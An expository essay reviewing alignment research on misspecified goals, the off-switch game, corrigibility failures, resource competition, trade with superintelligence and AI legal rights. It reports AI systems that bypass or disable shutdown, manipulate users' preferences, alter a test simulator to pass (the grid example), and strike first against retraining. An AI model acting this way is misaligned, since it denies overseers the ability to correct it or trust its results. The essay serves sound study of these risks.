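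| Utility | At the start | End, budget 100 | End, budget 400 | Best possible, budget 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 16 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 40 |
| Smallest score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Growth can make up for what the proxy omits only if people would accept more of something else instead. More revenue might compensate for a less varied feed, but nothing compensates for a lack of breathable air. In Neth's terms, Actual Balance holds at every budget if utility equals the lowest score.

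Neth distinguishes the loss relative to the present from the loss relative to the best possible state, and growth removes only the first. When the budget rises from 100 to 400 and utility is the sum, the loss relative to the present disappears, but the loss relative to the best state grows from 5.9 to 11.7. The example also assumes the system has the larger budget, and doesn't address whether humans and AIs would compete for the land and energy needed to provide it.

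Including every attribute in the proxy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They prove that, for any state where no attribute can rise without another falling, some such proxy leads the AI there. This holds even for the one of these states that people like least. In the content example, a proxy equal to the square of revenue plus half the squares of the other scores is highest at (10, 0, 0, 0). That state is worth 10, less than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out two attributes. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, and that estimating how likely they are would require assumptions about what training produces.

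The conclusion is therefore weaker if the budget isn't fixed. An optimizer with an incomplete goal still neglects whatever the goal omits, but this doesn't have to leave people worse off than before unless something omitted is hard to replace.

### Letting people change the goal

The basic model also assumes that the human chooses a proxy once and never revises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax this assumption and consider a robot that limits its side effects.

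If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. In the content example with a budget of 100, this prevents the loss but does nothing else, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of it. With a budget of 400, the system can raise revenue and engagement to about 12.3 each while leaving the others at 7. The sum is 38.6, close to the best possible 40, and the smallest score rises from 1 to 7. Growth combined with limits on side effects therefore helps even when the attributes can't replace one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.

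They also let the human check the world at regular intervals and decide whether to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because before the next check the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of some attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice is then to switch the robot off at once.

The results improve if the robot is efficient, that is, if it wastes no resources and lowers unmentioned attributes only to raise the proxy. The human can then choose which attributes to mention by their sensitivity, which is roughly how much utility rises per unit of resources spent on an attribute. In the content example, a score of 1 has a sensitivity of 1/2 and a score of 7 has a sensitivity of 1/14, so revenue and engagement are the right attributes to mention at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the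 proxy always mentions the J most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility. To keep those attributes in the proxy, the human must update it often enough to keep up with the robot's changes to the world. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which may happen before the world reaches its best state.

Combining updates with limits on side effects removes that shortfall. At each check, the human mentions only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the others unchanged. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, and then trade well-being for engagement until those are also at 5. It reaches the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), in two rounds.

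Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that. A more modest policy, stopping when things get worse, requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell when harm appears late or has other causes, such as a natural disaster or a hostile third party.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their solution works only if the robot doesn't hinder people from adjusting the proxy. A robot could hinder them by resisting correction, which is the subject of the off-switch argument, or by changing what they want. Neither can happen in the paper's model, because the robot pursues only its current proxy and the human's utility function never changes.

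*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows preferences to change. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob, who at first doesn't want to see them. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure at +100. If the system maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Recommender systems that maximize long-run engagement have a similar incentive, because clicks reflect what users want when they click.

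Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences doesn't work in general either. If he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he might otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal policy. Shortening the system's planning horizon helps somewhat but can create other incentives to influence people.

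In the content example, a system that planned across updates could make users care less about diversity and well-being. The designers would then find users less sensitive to those attributes and omit them from the next proxy, and each update would look like a success by the users' new standards. Updating the goal therefore works reliably only while people's judgments stay reasonably independent of the AI. Maier and colleagues also mention this kind of feedback, but they say they leave it out to keep their analysis simple and expect that it would only strengthen their case.

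### Catastrophe without a shared budget

Growth can't make up for harm that doesn't come from shifting resources between attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI that maintains the software of an energy grid. The AI is rewarded for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This creates a serious risk of a large blackout, even though nobody was competing for a limited resource.

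Marklund and colleagues' general model has no budget and compares two benchmarks. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result of behavior chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For instance, an untrained robot falls over and lies there harmlessly. The "primordial value" is the best expected result when a highly capable AI maximizes a goal that contains no information about those preferences. They have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it, so that doing nothing useful is much better than competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two values.

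The main theorem has these conditions:

- The designer fixes the goal before the AI learns about its environment, and the goal rewards outcomes, regardless of how the AI brings them about.
- The AI knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- Which outcomes the designer values is independent of which ones the AI can bring about.
- The values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing the value of one reveals nothing about the others.

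Under these conditions, an AI can stay at or above the safety threshold only if its goal contains enough information about what the designer wants:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true goal. V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result behind it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and grows as V̄ and σ̄ approach zero. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable AI trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. If every outcome has an attainability of only one in a thousand, the goal has to identify about a thousand safe outcomes before the AI can expect to find one it can achieve.

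Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound can be smaller. It is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, with a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for V̄ + σ̄/2 and an attainability of one in a billion. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard they are to reach.

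The assumption that the values of outcomes are independent is the most doubtful, because people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues partly relax it by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The same bound then applies, with p as the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this might not help much, because similar outcomes may tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a broad one, such as all the ways in which the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt, might contain an attainable outcome in almost any environment, making 1/p close to 1.

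A goal can also fail badly in a much simpler setting. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a final goal worth a large amount, for example 20. After each visit to the final goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state and needs a long time to leave it. If that takes 100 steps on average, the full cycle earns about 0.19 per step. If the proxy mistakenly treats the stepping stone as an end in itself and gives it a reward of 1, the agent does better by the proxy if it stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. The agent's time is the only scarce resource in this example.

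If a fixed goal can't contain enough information, designers can still limit the AI's capability. In the 2026 model, they can do this by penalizing policies that differ too much from the best uninformed ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure together beat the contemporary value. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Similarly, in the content example, stopping anywhere between (1, 1, 7, 7) and (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves people better off than at the start.

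Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. The theorem shows that a good level of pressure exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Limiting capability also gives up some of the benefits a more capable system could bring.

Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the goal would help, because the designer could react to what the AI does and the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave this to future work. They also note that developers often deploy systems with fixed parameters, and that these systems don't explicitly optimize a goal of this kind, though some may behave as if they did.

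Growth therefore doesn't generally protect against a misspecified goal. But both models assume that the goal stays fixed while the AI becomes very good at pursuing it. If people can correct the goal during that time, the main danger is that the AI changes the world faster than they can make corrections, or that it influences the corrections.

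## The off-switch argument with one overseer and one decision

People can correct a misspecified goal only if the AI lets them. An AI can't pursue its goal once it is off, so it seems to have a reason to resist shutdown, although the theorems on shutdown avoidance support this less firmly than people often assume. According to a well-known reassuring argument, an AI that is unsure what people want will be corrigible, meaning that it will let them correct it or switch it off. In the simplest version of the argument, one overseer makes one decision.

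### Why an uncertain AI would wait

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

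The human knows U and chooses rationally, so if the robot waits, the action goes ahead only when it would do no harm. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. Acting at once is worth E[U], and switching itself off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

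Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the human stops the action when U is −10.

Waiting helps the robot only because the human's decision depends on U. If something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch, waiting would only risk missing an action worth 2 on average.

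Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list much of what the model omits, including a second human, repeated decisions, errors in the robot's model and other sources of information about U. Some have since put more weight on the result. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that Stuart Russell, one of the model's creators, treated it in 2019 as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". The model also assumes a robot that already tries to maximize the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building one a difficult open problem. An AI with some other goal could be very unsure what people want and still have no reason to obey them.

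### An overseer who errs

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in the example, since each mistake either blocks a gain of 10 or allows a loss of 10. The robot stops deferring once e exceeds 0.4, which is also the probability that acting at once would be a mistake. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot inclined to act will defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, so a robot that is 99% sure that acting is right would bypass an overseer who errs more than 1% of the time.

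The limit can be even stricter when the stakes are unequal. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. Although Rob thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, it will book without asking if her answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. The limit is this low because a mistaken no would lose her 45 on average, while a mistaken yes would lose her only 5. Her answer could mislead Rob because of a bad connection, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

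Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her. If her answers are wrong 2% of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. An AI can therefore value information from people without giving them control.

Errors in the original paper are more realistic, because the human mostly errs when little is at stake. For this case, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a simple condition. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when

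|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

Here β measures the human's irrationality and is 0 for a perfectly rational person. If the AI's uncertainty halves, it defers over a range of expected values only a quarter as wide.

An AI sometimes shouldn't defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. An AI will defer to an overseer who makes mistakes only if it is unsure enough. They advise designers to make the AI's uncertainty accurate, because an overconfident AI is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. Neth objects that safety then depends on the AI's initial beliefs about human preferences, which are presumably as hard to specify as a reward function. Avoiding that difficulty was a main reason for making the AI uncertain.

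### An AI that sees more than its overseer

The human in the Off-Switch Game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In one of its examples, a person wants an AI's help to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

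| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on 2.0, for an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person then knows that any code awaiting approval is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75, the highest they can reach, so even an AI that fully shares the person's aims would bypass the switch half the time.

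Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the best strategies if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. They also prove that never waiting is among the best strategies if the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the human can see only the first digit. If the human can see the full number, the AI runs one of its two types of code without asking. The average result still improves, from 1 to 4/3.

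Full communication restores deference. In the original file-deletion example, once the AI tells the person which type of code it has, the person can allow only the right combinations, and the average rises to 2. Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an AI that always waits would almost never wait if it had one more possible message.

The AI in these examples bypasses the switch for the human's benefit, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to maximize them is a concern. They leave open how common such situations are in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead guarantees deference in an adapted version of the game by giving the AI separate utilities for safety. This deference no longer relies on uncertainty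 about goals, but always waiting can lead to a worse outcome, as it does in the file-deletion example.

### A wrong model of what people want

An AI may be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the human's preferences depend on a number θ, unknown to the AI and equally likely to be 0 or 1. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the Off-Switch Game.) A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

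With the error, the risky action looks better to the AI whether θ is 0 or 1. The AI is still unsure about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the error occurs and θ is 1, the human loses 50. These cases alone lower the expected result by 2.5, more than the 2 the AI could achieve at best.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color but isn't sure which color that is. The AI would have a reason to accept advice about the color, but not about whether to make paperclips. An AI could also lose the ability to understand a correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying system that discards concepts such as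 consent or harm because they don't improve its score, and then treats corrections involving those concepts as noise.

Carey considers several repairs. If designers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown instructions, the human can get an average of 0.9 in the example, but a faulty AI will avoid the switch if it can find another route to its goal. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it is working properly. Designers can also make shutdown exactly as rewarding as continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the AI slightly better off, for instance because the AI can use the switch's parts for something else. Carey concludes that the AI needs a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and that it must have no incentive to remove the module.

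Adam Gleave, who wrote *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) with Rachel Freedman, replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and doubts that CIRL's creators thought it solved this problem. But an off switch is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, including those where the AI's model is seriously wrong. Uncertainty about goals doesn't protect against an error that the uncertainty doesn't cover, so the argument for deference fails in this case.

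### When decisions repeat

Even an AI with a correct model has less reason to defer as it learns. In the original example, the human errs 5% of the time. Suppose the same decision comes up twice, the human's errors are independent, and the human's preferences don't change. If the human approves the first time, the probability that the action is good rises from 60% to about 97%. An objection the second time would cancel out the approval and bring the probability back to 60%, which still favors acting, so the AI has no reason to wait a second time.

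*Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. An AI that is unsure of its ideal goal can learn about that goal by observing people, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

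If the AI has learned people's preferences correctly, this may be harmless. In a comment on the objection, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains that many people are still unhappy because uncertainty about goals works only with a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to design, and they want corrigibility so that they don't have to rely on one.

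The AI may never be certain what goal a person has. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when the same action is best under two different goals, seeing a person choose it can't make the AI certain which of the two the person has. But the AI can stop deferring without being certain, if it is confident enough to outweigh the human's error rate.

Repetition also increases the value lost by shutting down. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The AI proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI learns that the action is bad, but with 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on and proposing the other one. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because choosing shutdown then indicates that no other action is worth trying. This solution works only if the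 human can evaluate long plans, or if the AI asks for permission at every small step.

Asking that often is burdensome. In the running example, an AI that is 99% sure gains only 0.1 by consulting a perfect overseer, so it won't ask if asking lowers the payoff by more than that. Gleave thinks people wouldn't want a household robot that asked before picking up each mug, and would prefer one that asks only when it is really unsure. Freedman and Gleave add that their disobedient AIs usually pause or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human rejected. Neth answers that a single irreversible action could be catastrophic, and that nobody has shown such failures to be rare.

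Deference can also come from training. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the Off-Switch Game to many steps and derives deference from rewards learned in training. Similarly, *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how training that rewards deference and penalizes shutdown avoidance plausibly makes deference stable. This kind of deference needn't fade as the AI learns what people want, but it depends on how well training works, so researchers have to test for it in real models.

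### Several overseers and several AIs

Agrawal and colleagues leave the case of several overseers to future work, but a small change to the running example shows that disagreement between people can undermine deference. Suppose Ann holds the switch and the action is worth +10 or −10 to her, with the same probabilities as before. The action is also worth 12 to Ben, and the AI maximizes their combined value. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 + 12 = 14. If the AI waits and Ann considers only herself, she allows the action 60% of the time, so the expected value is 0.6 × 22 = 13.2. The AI would therefore bypass the switch, even though Ann knows exactly what she wants.

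For this AI, an overseer who judges by a different standard is as unhelpful as one who makes mistakes. The AI would lose nothing by waiting if Ann judged by the same total. If people disagree about the standard, they need a procedure for using the switch, and the AI must have a reason to respect that procedure even when it expects a worse result.

Agrawal and colleagues study several AIs under one overseer. In their example, two AIs each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is a weighted average of what each would earn alone. Each AI expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If the other campaign were off, each AI would narrowly prefer to wait for the manager's decision. But when both are available, an AI that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign,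 which it expects to lose money. The only equilibrium without randomization is for both AIs to launch without asking, although each expects a better result if both wait. If the profits of the two campaigns simply added up, the AIs would still wait.

### Preferences that the AI can change

If the overseer's preferences change over time, the AI could keep deferring for longer, because old approvals go out of date and it has a reason to keep asking. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence in advance, so the AI can't influence it.

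An AI that can influence preferences may do better by persuading the human before it asks. In the running example, if it can ensure that the human will like the action, waiting is worth 10 by the human's new preferences instead of 6. The AI still leaves the switch alone and asks for permission, but it always gets permission, so its deference no longer protects the human from an action they originally didn't want.

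The same incentive led the recommender system to convert Bob. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily, but it soothes her worries about her health instead. Alice is satisfied and doesn't want to switch it off.

Serving only a person's original preferences creates a different problem. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves that ambition would push him to become a poet. If he later tries to switch it off, his unhappiness is no evidence about his original preferences, so the AI has no reason to let him.

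Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One lets the AI influence a person only if the result is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This is one of the overcautious objectives, but the researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count.

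The off-switch argument is therefore weaker in an open world, and it weakens further as AI becomes more capable. An AI with a sound model of people has good reason to wait for their decision while it still has much to learn from them. Once it can shape what they want, the switch may still work, but people may no longer want to use it when they should.

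## Competition for resources, trade and enforceable contracts

The off-switch argument is about an AI that wants to do what is best for people. An AI with some other goal may be indifferent to them, and according to a well-known argument, indifference is enough for catastrophe. Instrumental convergence implies that such an AI would still have a use for energy and materials, including the sunlight and farmland that people need to live. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at practically everything, could take these and would lose nothing it valued if people then died.

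The argument seems to rely on two closed-world assumptions. One is that the total stock of resources is fixed and small enough for people's share to matter. The other is that no institution makes the AI pay for what it takes.

### Why a large solar system doesn't protect Earth

Nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth. Some people who want faster AI development conclude that a superintelligence would collect energy elsewhere and leave Earth alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion.

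The comparison starts from the share of sunlight that Earth receives. Earth blocks a disc of light with a radius r of about 6,400 kilometers. At Earth's distance d, about 150 million kilometers, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap so that light could still reach Earth, it would give up this share of its income. The same share of $170 billion is $77.18 by Yudkowsky's more exact figure. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77 but doesn't do so merely because the sum is small.

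Yudkowsky argues that being rich doesn't give someone a reason to spend money on something they don't care about. This doesn't imply that Arnault never gives money away. An AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need some 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

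Sparing people does take a smaller share of a larger total, and an AI with even a very weak preference for their survival might give up one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky accepts that such a preference would be enough but doesn't think anyone knows how to instill it. Earth's resources are also the nearest to an AI built there, so it might use them up before it could reach the rest.

An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would not need Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count that as a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. When OpenAI tested its model o1 on a computer security exercise, the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the program and had it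 print the answer. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that trained systems will seek unlimited resources.

Dropping the assumption that total resources are fixed therefore weakens the conclusion for an AI with modest needs or a slight concern for humanity, but not for one that can always use more and has no reason to spare people.

### Trading with a more productive AI

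People might try to pay for the sunlight. The usual argument that they could relies on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Whether they gain depends on how much of one good each party gives up to produce another.

Suppose an AI and a farmer, Rosa, can each make computer chips or meals. The AI needs some meals, perhaps for people who work for it.

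| | Chips per hour | Meals per hour | What one meal costs in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Rosa | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is 100 times as productive as Rosa at making chips and 25 times as productive at making meals. But the AI gives up two chips for each meal it makes, while Rosa gives up only half a chip. If Rosa spends an hour making two meals and sells them to the AI for a chip each, she ends up with two chips instead of the one she could have made in that hour. The AI gets two meals for two chips instead of the four it would have given up to make them, so both are better off.

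Now suppose Rosa's plot of land would yield the AI 10 chips an hour if it put its own machines there. Her two meals save it only 4 chips an hour, even if it pays her nothing for them. Taking the plot is therefore better for the AI than any trade in meals. Ricardo's law is still correct, because trading with Rosa is better for the AI than ignoring her, but the law doesn't compare trade with theft.

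*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes the same point with energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person can make a video and trade it for two hamburgers, which saves the AI 10 joules. However, the AI could make 500 videos with the energy the person used for one. If the person makes a hundred videos a day, trade saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, while taking the person's energy would give it a million. If the AI had nothing to lose but the trade, it would do better to try to take the energy whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand.

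The result changes if a court protects Rosa's plot and the AI can't evade the court. She can rent the land to the AI for, say, 8 chips an hour, which leaves the AI a profit of 2. At the AI's cost of 2 chips a meal, her rent buys four meals an hour, twice as many as she could grow, and she doesn't have to work.

Whether an AI can take Rosa's plot without paying her depends on whether the court can enforce her ownership, and hardly at all on how much land exists elsewhere. An AI with a million other plots would still gain 10 chips an hour by taking hers, unless it already had more land than it could use. If the court could enforce its ruling, even an AI with no other land would have to pay her.

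Enforced ownership protects only people who own something. Rosa's neighbor Tom is as productive as she is but rents his land. An hour of his work is worth at most 4 chips to the AI, which will pay his landlord up to 10 for the land. Tom can't match that, so he may lose the means to feed himself even though everyone has obeyed the law.

### The horse analogy

Yudkowsky compares people to horses, which were sent to the glue factory when cars arrived, despite Ricardo's law. He argues that the law only applies if everyone's labor continues to exist, and that it isn't always profitable to feed a horse enough to keep it alive.

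*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees that trade wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence but disputes the explanation. In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Each country could carry on alone, so it trades only if trading makes it better off, a choice horses never had. If the ruler of England conquered Portugal, assigning each country the work it did comparatively well would still make sense, but the Portuguese would prosper only if the ruler wanted them to. On this view, the law of comparative advantage doesn't apply to horses because it covers only parties that own themselves and can refuse to trade.

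Both explanations matter because they describe different dangers. A horse that was free to refuse work could still have starved if its labor was worth less than its hay, which is Tom's problem. A horse that owned its pasture could have rented it to a car factory, as Rosa does with her plot. People own land and companies, including those that own today's AI systems, and they have governments that can tax and redistribute. The analogy therefore best fits people without property or political influence, although it fits everyone if an AI can ignore property and governments.

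### Wages when AI can do all work

Tom's position depends on what human work would be worth. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as the ability to do all valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. In his model, compute is limited at any time but grows without bound. Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth, such as producing energy, and supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows and may include crafts and hospitality.

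Restrepo proves that this economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages depend on how much compute it would take to replace a person:

wage = A × c

In the long run, a person who does work that AI systems also do earns c × A, where c is the compute needed to reproduce the person's work and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Supplementary work that only people do pays less, because otherwise it would be worth automating.

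In the example with chips and meals, this corresponds to an AI so large that it makes many meals itself. The price of a meal then settles at the AI's own cost of 2 chips, and Rosa earns 4 chips for an hour of work, four times what she could make herself. However, her wage stays at 4 chips as the AI economy grows. In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income falls towards zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's computing capacity might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would amount to one part in 10²⁶ of that capacity.

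Even so, Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. In the proof, a representative 1% of the workforce moves to a zone without AI, where they can produce as much per person as people did before AGI. If they had been earning less than that outside the zone, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must have been earning at least as much as before.

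The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that if land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it, and the argument fails. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. He adds that total income from scarce inputs other than compute, including wages and rents, would rise in any case, and that this benefits people because "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

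Total income can therefore rise while Tom goes hungry, since Rosa and his landlord receive the rent. Restrepo's result is good evidence that full automation need not make human work worthless. But because the model assumes a competitive market, in which nobody takes anything by force and every owner gets paid, the result is no evidence that a superintelligence would respect human property.

Summaries of the work can omit some of these conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated, because most of it isn't important enough. The article also quotes the paper's more cautious sentence, which calls this an "intriguing possibility". Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise the economic definition of AGI and describe the results as predictions about a world with abundant computing resources.

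The transition to that world could also be rough. If algorithms are the limiting factor, the last task that a group of workers can do may suddenly become automatable, and their wages drop at once. Wages change more gradually if the limit is compute, as firms automate one task after another.

The claim that people will be safe because a superintelligence can trade with them depends on ownership being enforced, and it fails if the AI can take what it wants.

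### Giving AI systems something to lose

The discussion so far has treated the rules as fixed, with ownership either enforced or not. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the rules to protect humans. The law would let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue over harm done to them, much as corporations can.

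The argument concerns misaligned AI systems of moderate power, which can plan strategically and might win or lose a conflict with humanity. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI has somewhat different goals will want to retrain or replace it, and has the legal right to do so. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between "humans" and "AIs". For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or bringing them under total control. For AIs, it means permanently disempowering humanity. In each cell of the table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

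| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and likewise for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would prefer peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs ranked in the same order produce one.

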